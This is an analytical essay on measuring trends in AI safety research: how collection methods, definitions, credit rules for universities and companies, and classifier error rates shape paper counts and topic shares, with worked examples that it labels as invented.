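The definitions and the language conferences probably caused most of the disagreement, with chance and labelling errors adding some. Checking this would take little work. The three-conference team has already published its labels, and Silva plans to release hers once a venue accepts the paper. The two lists for 2020 contain at most 60 different papers between them, so one person could read every abstract.

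## What do hand-picked and citation-traced collections show?

People have read thousands of safety abstracts, usually after narrowing the candidates with search terms, a list of organisations or citation links. The resulting collections include work that the conference counts leave out, such as preprints, journal articles and papers from before 2019. Their topic shares are harder to interpret, because the choice of where to look partly determines which topics turn up.

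### How the first papers shape a collection

Citation tracing starts with a few hand-picked papers. The person building the collection can look through those papers' reference lists or find later papers that cite them, then remove anything irrelevant and perhaps repeat the process with the papers that remain.

Suppose a collection includes every paper that cites at least three papers on a starting list. Take two invented topics, A and B, with 1,000 papers each, where every paper cites 20 earlier papers on its own topic. The starting list covers topic A well and topic B badly.

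| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a reference is on the starting list | 25% | 5% |
| Starting papers cited, on average | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of citing at least three | 91% | 8% |
| Papers found | about 909 | about 75 |

The chances assume that each reference is independent of the others. The two topics are the same size, but A has 92% of the papers found. The ratio of A papers to papers on the other topic was five to one in the starting list and is twelve to one in the collection. Even careful screening can't correct this, because it only removes papers.

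The direction of tracing also affects the dates of the papers found, because following references backwards finds nothing newer than the starting papers and following citations forwards finds nothing older.

### Two collections from 2020

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) collected papers for *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* by searching databases instead of working outward from starting papers. They chose eleven areas, including interpretability, value alignment, fairness and AI policy, and wrote a query for each. They adjusted the queries on Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were relevant, then ran them on Web of Science and Google Scholar. The 90% figure measures precision, not recall. They left out verifiability because they could not find a query that gave clean results.

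The searches covered 1985 to 2019 and showed a marked increase in research from 2015. Interpretability, including explainable AI, contributed the most growth. Adversarial robustness also grew strongly, as did value alignment, from a much smaller base. Reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what people wanted, got little attention.

This collection puts more weight on interpretability than Toner and Acharya's clusters did. Much of its interpretability work was probably applied prediction with a readable model and had little to do with looking inside neural networks, which may explain the difference. The keyword "machine learning" appears on 3,052 papers, so the collection has at least that many. "Decision trees" appears 1,017 times and "fuzzy systems" 929 times. People often choose these older techniques because their rules are easy to read. *Expert Systems with Applications*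 published more of the technical papers than any other journal.

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) includes only papers motivated by concern about transformative AI (TAI), meaning systems powerful enough to change society on a vast scale. It excludes papers that someone would probably have written anyway. Riedel and Deibel adopted this rule partly to avoid including every paper on adversarial examples. Their database has about 930 items, while Toner and Acharya's largest adversarial cluster has 4,406 papers.

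Only about 360 of those items belong to the part that Riedel and Deibel tried to make complete: formally written research from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with a safety focus. They sorted papers into just two subjects, technical safety and "meta safety" (forecasting, governance and strategy), so the database can't give a share for robustness or interpretability. It does show how much a list of organisations can affect a trend:

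| Technical safety papers | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| From everyone else (by subtraction) | 19 | 32 | +68% |
| Total | 92 | 82 | −11% |

Adding blog posts and other web content turns the fall into a rise. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall. Organisations may have been slow to report new papers, but that should have reduced the count of meta safety papers too, and it didn't. Riedel and Deibel's dating rule should have increased the 2020 count, because a preprint moves to a later year when a journal or conference publishes it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper available since at least 2017, counts as a 2020 paper for this reason.

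Collections of papers miss research that is never published. Juric, Sandic and Brcic note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its work on agent foundations, had decided not to publish most of its research. The number of papers on agent foundations could therefore fall while work on the topic continued.

### Searching for "safe", "robust" and "align"

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review combined a search with citation tracing. To match the search, a paper had to contain an AI term, one of the three safety words, and a word linked to some stage of a system's life, such as "train", "deploy" or "delete". The search found 2,666 papers, and citation tracing added another 117.

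The final set of 383 papers excludes those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. Citation-traced papers were 4% of the candidates but would make up 31% of the final set if all of them passed the screening. At least two of the 11 starting papers are about inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from behaviour.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of papers per year had grown at an increasing rate since 2016, which they attributed partly to the spread of deep learning. Safe reinforcement learning was prominent. Words such as "control", "agent" and "explore" stood out in the abstracts, and there was enough work on training safer agents in simulation for it to have its own category of methods. When they grouped papers by risk, though, the largest group was "noise and outliers", which covers problems like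 mislabelled training data and corrupted inputs.

The search terms favoured both results. "Reinforcement learning" was one of the AI terms, while "language model" and "neural network" were not. "Robust" is the usual word for a method that copes with noise. The search also took place in late 2023, before most research on jailbreaks.

### Adding 35 laboratories and researchers

Peer-reviewed indexes miss a lot of new safety research because much of it first appears in preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 study of alignment texts for this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers to their earlier collection, keeping the same inclusion rules. The new corpus has 1,780 safety papers and runs to July 2025.

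If the corpus still contains all 383 earlier papers, the other 1,397 make up 78% of it. A topic's overall share is then 22% of its share among the earlier papers plus 78% of its share among the added ones. A topic with 30% of the earlier papers and 5% of the added ones would drop to about 10% of the corpus without losing any papers.

The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, along with specialists such as the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on how AI systems and people can cooperate. Including such specialists may help explain why problems between agents are so common. At least 66 papers (3.7%) are about agents failing to coordinate, compared with 0.9% for all multi-agent safety in Silva's conference count.

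Large laboratories also publish a lot of ordinary machine learning research, and some of it appears to have passed the screening. For example, the corpus includes "Consistency Models", a 2023 paper on generating images, under the label "malicious deepfake".

The order of the risk categories changed considerably between the two collections:

| Risk | Rank in the 2025 review | Rank in the 2026 corpus | Labels in the 2026 corpus |
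|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 1 | 6 | 339 |
| Lack of monitoring | 2 | 2 | 593 |
| System misspecification | 3 | 1 | 795 |
| Lack of control enforcement | 4 | 5 | 367 |
| Unsafe exploration | 5 | 4 | 394 |
| Adversarial attacks | 6 | 7 | 314 |
| Changing conditions ("non-stationary distributions") | 7 | 3 | 470 |
| Undesirable behaviour | 8 | – | no such category |
| Domain-specific risks | no such category | 8 | 235 |

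The new sources probably caused some of this, but the categories also changed. Of the 795 labels for misspecification, 282 are "Suboptimal modeling choices", which is vague enough to fit many papers.

The last column gives the number of labels, not papers. One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three detailed labels for risks and up to three for methods. The method labels add up to 3,813, or 2.1 per paper. A group's label count therefore gives only a range for its number of papers. For example, the 944 robustness labels could belong to anywhere from 315 to 944 papers.

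| Group of methods | Labels | Share of labels | Possible share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and adversarial resilience | 944 | 24.8% | 18–53% |
| Monitoring, detection and evaluation | 559 | 14.7% | 11–31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 526 | 13.8% | 10–30% |
| Reward modelling and learning | 471 | 12.4% | 9–26% |
| Forecasting and metascience | 393 | 10.3% | 11–22% |
| Theoretical foundations | 348 | 9.1% | 8–20% |
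| Safe deployment engineering | 290 | 7.6% | 5–16% |
| Safety control and capability containment | 282 | 7.4% | 5–16% |

Robustness has the most labels, with 944, but only 212 of them concern attack-related subjects such as adversarial training and backdoors. The most common label in the group, used 217 times, is for models that have to work on data unlike their training data. Interpretability is less prominent than in Silva's count, at most 30% compared with her 35%.

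The older topics are well represented in this corpus. Reward modelling and inverse reinforcement learning share a label that covers 122 papers, compared with 78 for fine-tuning with human or AI feedback. Attacks that make small changes to an input have 130 papers. Jailbreaking has 82 and adversarial prompts have 60, for a combined total of 82 to 142 papers, depending on how many have both labels. These totals combine all years, so they can't show whether the newer topics were overtaking the older ones by 2025.

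### A database built with Claude

In 2026, a newcomer to the field used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to build a database of safety papers published since 2020. Claude first searched for safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers. Collecting every paper that cited at least three of these produced about 8,000. Claude then read and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about safety. Later additions brought the total close to 4,000.

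Requiring three citations excludes papers that mention safety research only in passing, but also safety papers with few links to the starting list. In the invented example, a paper on topic A has a 91% chance of inclusion if it cites 20 papers on its topic, 61% if it cites 12 and 17% if it cites six. Short workshop papers are less likely to be included, and so are the first papers on a new topic, which have little earlier work to cite.

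Papers from 2020 and 2021 could cite only the starting papers that already existed, so the database's builder expects to have missed more papers from those years than from later ones. That would make the field's growth look steeper than it was.

Citation tracing can miss work from separate research communities, whatever its date. The robotics researchers who produced most of Toner and Acharya's reward-learning papers had little reason to cite three works from a list of AI safety papers. The builder also found that the database had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published well-known interpretability research, because the method relied on arXiv versions of papers.

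Most research on adversarial examples also seems to be missing. Carlini's list has more than 13,000 papers on that subject, most from after 2019, while this database had only about 8,000 candidates on all subjects. Papers on adversarial examples tend to cite the same few classics, so including three of those classics in the starting list would probably have added thousands more candidates. Either the starting list must have had few of them or the citation data was badly incomplete.

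### Findings that the rules did not favour

A keyword search can favour a topic as strongly as a starting list can. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) searched 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the main archive of language-processing papers. They kept those that matched at least two of seven keywords: "alignment", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforcement", "preferences" and "sociotechnical". They then removed irrelevant groups of papers, which left 790. Annotators read the titles and abstracts of these papers and judged 497 to be about alignment. Of those, 281 dealt with the social side of alignment in text-based systems.

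Of the 281 papers, 75 treat alignment as optimising for people's preferences. This count is little guide to the balance of topics in alignment research, because an abstract about RLHF could easily contain three of the seven keywords, while one about jailbreaks or interpretability might contain none. The most common label for what was to be aligned was "underspecified", meaning that the abstract didn't make it clear. This result is more informative because nothing in the search favoured vague papers.

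The same reasoning applies to the larger collections. Safe reinforcement learning was prominent in a review that searched for "safe" and "reinforcement learning", and adversarial examples were scarce in a database designed to leave most of them out. But the 2025 review had no search term for interpretability, and "lack of monitoring", the category that contains interpretability research, was still the second-largest risk group. That ranking is better evidence of the topic's importance than its lead in the 2020 study, which searched for interpretability by name.

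## How much of the counted work comes from universities?

Most of the topic counts include papers from universities, companies, government laboratories and nonprofits alike. Silva links the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the release of chat models, which companies build. If company researchers also wrote most of the new papers, academics might have changed their own topics very little. Finding out requires a rule for deciding which papers are academic.

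### Four ways to credit a paper

- Any university author: a paper is academic if at least one author works at a university.
- First author: a paper belongs to the sector of the person listed first, who in machine learning has usually done most of the work.
- Majority of authors: a paper belongs to the sector that employs more than half of its authors.
- Fractional credit: each author receives an equal part of the paper, and each sector receives its authors' parts.

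Take an invented paper with five authors. The first author and one other work at universities, and the remaining three work at a company.

| Rule | Credit to universities | Credit to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any author from the sector | 1 | 1 |
| First author | 1 | 0 |
| Majority of authors | 0 | 1 |
| Fractional credit | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The any-author rule counts a joint paper once for each sector, so the sector totals can add up to more than the number of papers. Some counts avoid this by putting joint work in a separate category. *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (Our World in Data, 2026) does this for AI models, classifying a team as a collaboration if at least 30% of its authors come from each sector. The invented paper is a collaboration by that standard.

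Authors with two employers complicate every rule. *What holds AI safety together?* analyzes co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and describes a network connected by a small group of people with several affiliations, who often switched between universities and companies in mid-career. If the second university author of the invented paper also had a company post, and the person counting used only the company post, the university share of the fractional credit would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the rest would rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

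The choice of rule affects only joint papers. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) estimated how common these are in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*. Publication databases often lack affiliations for AI conferences, so they extracted them from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. They found 1,919 papers with authors from both sectors, or 9.3%. Switching rules could therefore move academia's share of those papers by at most about nine percentage points. (Their "academia" is everything except companies, so it includes hospitals, nonprofits and government bodies.)

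*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives totals for safety research under two of the rules. It covers papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With whole-paper counting, the universities had 795 papers on safety and reliability and the companies had 383, so the universities' share was 67%. With fractional credit, the totals were 438 and 255, and the share was 63%. Both shares depend on which institutions are compared, and adding a seventh university would raise them, so neither is an estimate of universities' share of all safety research.

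### ETO's ranking of institutions

ETO ranks organisations by their number of safety articles from 2019 to 2024, using the any-author rule. Carnegie Mellon University comes first with 646, followed by Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (452), Stanford (445) and Berkeley (412). The highest-ranked company is seventh, with 363, and Microsoft is tenth, with 326. IBM (241), Amazon (194), Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Meta (124) rank lower.

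Universities dominate the top of this ranking, but the ranking covers little of the field. The top ten organisations' totals add up to 4,424, which is at most 8% of the roughly 56,000 safety articles that ETO's figures imply. The top ten companies' totals add up to 1,787, or about 3%. Thousands of other organisations could have written the rest, and the ranking gives no total for all universities or all companies.

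Companies rank higher among heavily cited papers. ETO also ranks organisations on a set of much more heavily cited articles, which is probably about a tenth of all safety articles, judging by ETO's percentages. The leading company rises to third place in this ranking. About a third of that company's safety articles are in the set, compared with a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

Missing affiliations make all these totals too low. ETO leaves an author's organisation blank when none of its sources lists an employer, so the article may not count towards the university or company where the author worked. These gaps could change the order only if they were more common at some organisations than at others. For example, if ETO had affiliations for 95% of Carnegie Mellon's articles and 85% of Tsinghua's, the true totals would be about 680 and 692, and Tsinghua would be first.

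The gaps in the data are probably uneven. ETO warns that its coverage of Chinese publications is incomplete, and that it doesn't link parts of an organisation to their parent, so "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" can appear as separate bodies. It takes each organisation's type from a public registry, so a company missing from the registry has no type. An important laboratory can also be missing. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, one of ETO's five sources, and had to collect them from the company's website.

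### Safety organisations behind the conference papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* classified papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and looked for the organisations behind the safety papers. It searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

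About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed link to a university. The share was 56% in 2019 (5 of 9 papers) and 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve). The 2019 figure is very uncertain, but even the low end of its 95% interval, about 21% to 86%, is above 16%. The team estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, and including them would raise the 2026 figure by only a percentage point or two.

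That leaves 804 papers from 2026 with no link to a listed organisation, compared with 4 from 2019. The team concludes that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, and its numbers support this. Some of the 804 papers could come from companies that aren't on the list, government laboratories or independent researchers, so they shouldn't all be counted as university work.

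Some of the 150 linked papers come from universities. A professor's paper counts as linked if its acknowledgements name a listed funder, and Open Philanthropy alone appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years. A paper that a student writes during a fellowship also counts, because the team credits fellowship programmes even if they appear only in the acknowledgements. The papers are divided by whether they have ties to known safety organisations, not by whether they come from companies or universities.

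The team also named a lead organisation for each linked paper. The results depend heavily on the rule:

| Organisation | Papers as lead organisation | Papers with any affiliated author |
|---|---|---|
| MATS (a fellowship programme) | 48 | – |
| Mila (a research institute in Quebec) | 46 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | – | 74 |
| Anthropic | – | 51 |

(A dash means that the written account gives no figure.)

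Google DeepMind has authors on 107 papers but led only 42 of them, so others led 61%. The team counted a company as the lead only if its own authors led the work, and one DeepMind co-author among university authors was not enough. The team was deliberately less strict with organisations that aren't companies, and credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. Comparing Mila's 46 papers with Google DeepMind's 42 is therefore unfair.

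By the any-author figures, the three leading laboratories (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) have at most 232 papers between them, about 10% of the safety papers in the count. Interpretability makes up 28% of the total. Without those 232 papers, its share would fall to 20% if all of them were about interpretability, and rise to 31% if none were. The three laboratories' papers therefore can't be the main reason for the topic's size, although other companies may have written some of the remaining papers.

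### Do universities and companies study different topics?

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The papers date from January 2022 to July 2024. The report includes a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked for one of the companies.

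| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (RLHF and its successors) | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller topics with at least one paper | 11 | 14% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

Companies had a commercial reason to work on the largest topic. Delaney and colleagues point out that RLHF began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. The closest categories in the two conference counts, alignment training and scalable oversight, together make up 23% to 27% of safety papers. This suggests that human feedback made up a larger share of companies' safety papers than of the field's as a whole. The comparison is rough, because the conference counts cover different years, use different categories and include some of the companies'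 own papers.

The two topics with no papers are weaker evidence of a difference. Delaney and colleagues describe both as new approaches that people in universities and civil society were exploring, but they didn't count university papers. They also acknowledge that DeepMind had done relevant work on interactions between AI systems, which their search missed because, for instance, the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked their keywords. They knew of only one paper from anyone that was expressly about control (keeping a model from causing harm even if it has goals its developer didn't intend). Control was still rare later, with 9 of the 2,328 papers in the three-conference count.

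Papers also give an incomplete picture of what companies study. Delaney and colleagues think companies may be especially reluctant to publish robustness research because it could help attackers. The 13% could therefore be too low as a measure of the companies' effort.

In a more recent comparison that includes universities, Strauss and colleagues kept papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that matched a safety keyword and that a language model judged relevant. A model then assigned each paper to one of eight categories. They report that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while ethics and bias was far more prominent in university research. A peer-reviewed version by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026), also called *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, uses the same number of papers from the same period, so it isn't a second count.

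They also searched all the generative AI papers, including those not about safety, for words related to particular risks and uses. The figures below use fractional credit. The universities published 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies, so a university-to-company ratio above 2.3 means a subject took up a larger share of university research than of company research.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
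|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

The universities paid relatively more attention to misinformation and medicine, while the companies paid more to accuracy. Several of these numbers are small, and only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones were about safety. Still, the table shows that the two groups had different interests.

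None of this measures how the topics of university papers changed over time. Strauss and colleagues discuss yearly topic trends only for the companies. Their search terms, such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", would also miss most early research on attacking image classifiers, so a yearly chart for the universities would leave out much of the older work. No 2025 or 2026 count seems to give yearly topic shares for university papers. The shift in academic research has been measured only indirectly, through counts that mix universities with everyone else.

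In Silva's mixed count, the combined groups rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Academics very probably shifted toward these groups too, but the size of their shift could be quite different from 42 points. If academics had stayed at 18%, companies and other outsiders would have had to write at least 51% of all the safety papers in 2025, even if every paper they wrote was in these groups. That seems unlikely, because the three leading laboratories have authors on only about a tenth of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences.

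## How do classification choices change the answer?

People disagree about whether a paper is about safety and which topic it belongs to, even when they know who wrote it. The distinction between safety and reliability matters most here because work on image classifiers, where the shift supposedly began, could be counted as either.

### Image classifiers at the border

Both conference counts use a narrow definition of safety that excludes most research on image classifiers. Silva acknowledges that older research agendas treat robustness as part of safety, but she doesn't want ordinary gains in reliability to count as safety research.

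The table shows how much this choice could matter. Its totals, 26 safety papers in 2020 and 744 in 2025, come from the three-conference count. The robustness figures are invented.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, narrow definition | 26 | 744 |
| Robustness papers among them | 10 | 90 |
| Robustness share | 38% | 12% |
| Robustness papers that the definition excludes | 150 | 400 |
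| Robustness share with those papers included | 91% | 43% |

Robustness's share of safety papers falls by 26 percentage points under the narrow definition and 48 under the broad one, so leaving out image classifiers would hide part of the shift. It would be very hard to reverse the decline by changing the definition. For the share to have stayed at 91%, the definition would have to have excluded 6,450 robustness papers from 2025, more than half of all the papers the three conferences accepted that year.

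The leading topic in 2025 is much less certain. Suppose that under the narrow definition, interpretability has 223 of the 744 papers, or 30%, and is well ahead of robustness. Adding back 134 excluded robustness papers, about 1% of the papers accepted that year, would be enough to put robustness first. Adding back all 400 would give robustness more than twice as many papers as interpretability. Interpretability would therefore have overtaken robustness under the narrow definition, while under the broad one robustness would have lost ground but led throughout.

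The invented numbers of excluded papers are plausible, judging by Stanford HAI's keyword counts of papers on security and safety, but real numbers would take some work to get. Silva suggests that readers who prefer a broad definition can add her reliability class to safety. But that class also contains work on uncertainty and on explaining narrow models. Her second stage assigned topics only to safety and ethics papers, so adding the class would give a larger total but no share for robustness.

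Disagreement over definitions is greatest where most safety research appears. Silva's classifications agreed with Roytburg and Miller's on about 97% of the matched papers at FAccT, an ethics conference, but only 37% at NeurIPS.

### Borders between topics

Jailbreaks can count as adversarial robustness or as a separate topic. A reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, the post that introduced the Claude-built database, objected that the database's "Adversarial Robustness" category was too coarse and should be split into several kinds of jailbreak. Silva's count separates robustness from red-teaming, where she probably put most jailbreaks. Merging the two would move robustness from the fourth-largest subdomain to the second-largest.

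*A genealogy of AI safety* places RLHF in its "technical safety" family, but also says that it "stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice". Silva's ranking is quite sensitive to how many RLHF papers count as safety. If she had classed another 364 RLHF papers (about 0.5% of her corpus) as safety, alignment training would have been her largest subdomain, ahead of interpretability by 762 papers to 761. Removing alignment training from safety would raise interpretability's share of safety papers from 34.9% to 42.7%.

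It is also unclear whether older reward learning and RLHF are one line of work or two. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning in one category, "value learning & specification". *A genealogy of AI safety* separates value learning from RLHF and groups it with philosophy and strategy. An invented field shows what follows:

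| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reward learning under its older names | 30 | 50 |
| RLHF | 0 | 200 |
| Shares if they are two topics | 30% and 0% | 5% and 20% |
| Share if they are one topic | 30% | 25% |

If the newer papers are counted as a separate topic, reward learning has collapsed and a new topic has replaced it, whereas if they are counted as reward learning, a long-running topic has shrunk slightly. The better description depends on how much the newer papers draw on the older ones, which paper counts don't measure.

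Explainability is harder to classify because it is close to safety, ethics and reliability. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to make opaque models easier to understand. Silva matched 344 papers from their explainability category to her own corpus. Her first stage had put 44.5% of them in reliability, 19.2% in safety, 18.3% in ethics and 18.0% in general machine learning. So a count that merges explainability with interpretability includes a lot of work that hers leaves out. Toner and Acharya searched for both, and interpretability made up 33% of their papers, compared with 35% in Silva's count. These percentages cover different work and are calculated from different totals, so their similarity isn't evidence that the topic is stable.

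Evaluation can be a paper's topic or its method. A researcher who builds a new attack and tests it on ten models is using evaluation as a method, but the paper's topic is attacks. Evaluation is the topic of only about 5% of Silva's safety papers, while 93.8% of them use automated metrics to score a system in some way. Anyone who says that safety research has "turned to evaluation" therefore needs to explain which kind they mean.

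Terminology affects the count even when the field's boundaries stay the same. Toner and Acharya noted a growing number of overlapping terms, including trustworthy, responsible, beneficial and friendly AI. The word "safety" may also be becoming less common. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If researchers also drop the word, a search for "safety" will find fewer papers on the same work.

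### Papers that fit two topics

When a count allows only one label per paper, someone has to decide how to count papers on two topics. In an invented set of 100 papers, 20 are only about robustness, 20 only about alignment training, 30 about both, and 30 about other things.

| Labelling rule | Robustness | Alignment training | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, robustness preferred | 50% | 20% | 30% |
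| One label, alignment training preferred | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Several labels | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| One label's worth of credit, split equally | 35% | 35% | 30% |

Suppose the next year's papers have the same mix, but the labeller now favours alignment training over robustness when a paper fits both. Robustness drops from 50% to 20%. This could happen even if the written rule stays the same. Authors might present the same kind of paper as robustness research one year and alignment research the next, and a classifier that reads abstracts will tend to follow their framing. Counting every label that fits a paper would show no change in this example.

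When a paper can have several labels, a topic's share of papers can rise just because labellers start assigning more labels per paper. Publishing the average number of labels per paper each year makes this easy to check.

Silva's instructions allowed the model to record a secondary subdomain as well as a primary one, but her published shares use only the primary. Recounting with both would show how much the trend depends on assigning each paper to a single subdomain. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper, and then each author, by the balance of safety and ethics keywords. They found that only 9.5% of papers were mixed, compared with 51% of authors who had at least two papers. Counting papers individually therefore misses much of the overlap between safety and ethics.

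### Why precision falls when safety papers are rare

A classifier's precision depends on how common safety papers are in the set it reads. Let *s* be the fraction of papers that are about safety, *R* the classifier's recall, and *F* its false-positive rate, the fraction of other papers that it wrongly labels as safety. Out of all the papers, a fraction *Rs* get a correct safety label and a fraction *F*(1 − *s*) get a wrong one, which gives

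precision = *Rs* ÷ (*Rs* + *F*(1 − *s*))

Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The table shows the results of applying it to 10,000 papers chosen to include plenty of safety research and to 10,000 ordinary AI papers.

| | Safety-rich sample | Ordinary corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 3,000 (30%) | 200 (2%) |
| Other papers | 7,000 | 9,800 |
| Correct safety labels | 2,400 | 160 |
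| Wrong safety labels | 350 | 490 |
| Precision | 87% | 25% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but the second has far fewer safety papers to find and far more other papers that it could wrongly count as safety papers. To reach 87% precision there, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.24%, or one mistake in every 420 other papers.

ETO measured its classifier's errors on a sample rich in safety research, and the results imply a false-positive rate of about 13%. At that rate, ETO would have labelled more than a tenth of all AI articles as safety research. It labelled only 2% to 3%, so the rate across the whole corpus must be much lower. That makes sense, because ETO looked for articles that might be about safety when it built the sample, and most AI articles are easier to rule out.

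The validation sample doesn't measure precision across the whole corpus. If ETO labels 3% of AI articles as safety and finds 80% of the actual safety articles, then safety would make up about 2.7% of AI research at the measured precision of 73%, but 0.9% at a precision of 25%.

### Errors that create a trend

Even a classifier with constant error rates can distort measured growth. Suppose safety papers grow from 0.5% to 6.4% of a corpus, nearly 13-fold, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly labels 1.75% of the other papers as safety. The measured share would rise from 2.2% to 8.0%, less than fourfold, because false positives make up most of the total in the early year but only a small part of it in the later one.

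A constant rate of false positives in Silva's first stage would produce the steady gap she found between her two stages. This makes her figure of 13-fold growth more believable than the gap alone suggests. But a second stage that was too strict with old papers could have left a similar gap, so this isn't proof.

Topic shares have an extra source of error, because a classifier may find some topics more easily than others. If it finds 90% of robustness papers and 45% of jailbreak papers every year, the measured ratio of robustness to jailbreak papers will always be twice the true ratio, but it will still double or halve when the true ratio does. If recall changes over time, the trend can be wrong too. Suppose the two topics have equal numbers of papers in both the first and last years. If recall for robustness stays at 90% while recall for jailbreaks rises from 50% to 90%, robustness will seem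 to fall from 64% of these papers to 50%, although its true share was 50% in both years.

Mislabelling between neighbouring topics can create a false trend even when the error rate is constant. Suppose that robustness has 100 papers in both the first and last years, while red-teaming grows from 10 to 1,000, and that the classifier gives 10% of each topic's papers the other topic's label. It counts 91 robustness papers in the first year (90 correct and 1 mislabelled) and 190 in the last (90 correct and 100 mislabelled). Robustness appears to have doubled, although the true number of papers did not change. Small topics next to large, fast-growing ones are the most vulnerable to this error, and adversarial robustness is one of them in the recent conference data.

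### How well language models agree with people

Recent tests suggest that LLMs are much better at assigning broad categories than narrow ones. Shahi and Hummel (2026), in *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining*, gave several open models the titles and abstracts of scientific papers that people had already labelled. The labels had three levels, such as life sciences, then medicine, then virology. The models did best when they chose a top-level field, then a subject within it, then a topic within that subject. This method beat the best earlier systems at the top level but reached only about 50% accuracy at the topic level.

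That 50% probably understates how well LLMs would sort safety papers. Some topics in the scheme are hard to tell apart, and one label combines hydrology, limnology (the study of lakes), water chemistry and several other subjects. Sorting papers into fewer than 20 well-defined safety topics should be easier. Still, the result is a reason to trust a safety total more than the share of a single subdomain.

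Working down the levels also carries early mistakes forward, since a model that chooses the wrong field can't choose the right topic. Silva's method has the same weakness. Her second-stage model could flag a paper as belonging in a different class, but she didn't apply those corrections.

*The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on processing African languages, better shows how models classify papers on a rare subject. From the same 36,494 papers, GPT-4.1 selected 1,630 as relevant and Gemini 2.5 selected 2,281, with 1,569 in common. People then read Gemini's selection and confirmed 1,902 papers, about 5% of the 36,494, which is close to safety's share of recent conference papers. Gemini's precision was therefore 83%, while GPT-4.1 had missed at least 333 of the confirmed papers.

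Most of the disagreements were about papers on Arabic, for example from Egypt or Morocco, so they seem to have come from an unclear border and not from random slips. The choice of model alone changed the count by 40%. Someone who used GPT-4.1 for the early years and Gemini for the later ones would have found a boom. (A change of model can also make little difference. Silva estimates that her second model would have kept 12.5% of papers for safety and ethics combined, compared with 12.1% for the original.)

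Some researchers change labellers partway through a series. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) labels conference submissions from 2020 to 2025 with the subfield their authors chose. Authors didn't choose subfields in earlier years, so an LLM assigned each earlier paper to exactly one of the same 62 subfields. Any jump in a topic's count between 2019 and 2020 could therefore come from the change of labeller. Running the LLM on some of the later papers and comparing its choices with the authors' would show how large that effect is.

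### The case for each definition

Silva asks what the field now means by safety, and her narrow definition suits that question. It also excludes routine improvements that researchers would have made anyway.

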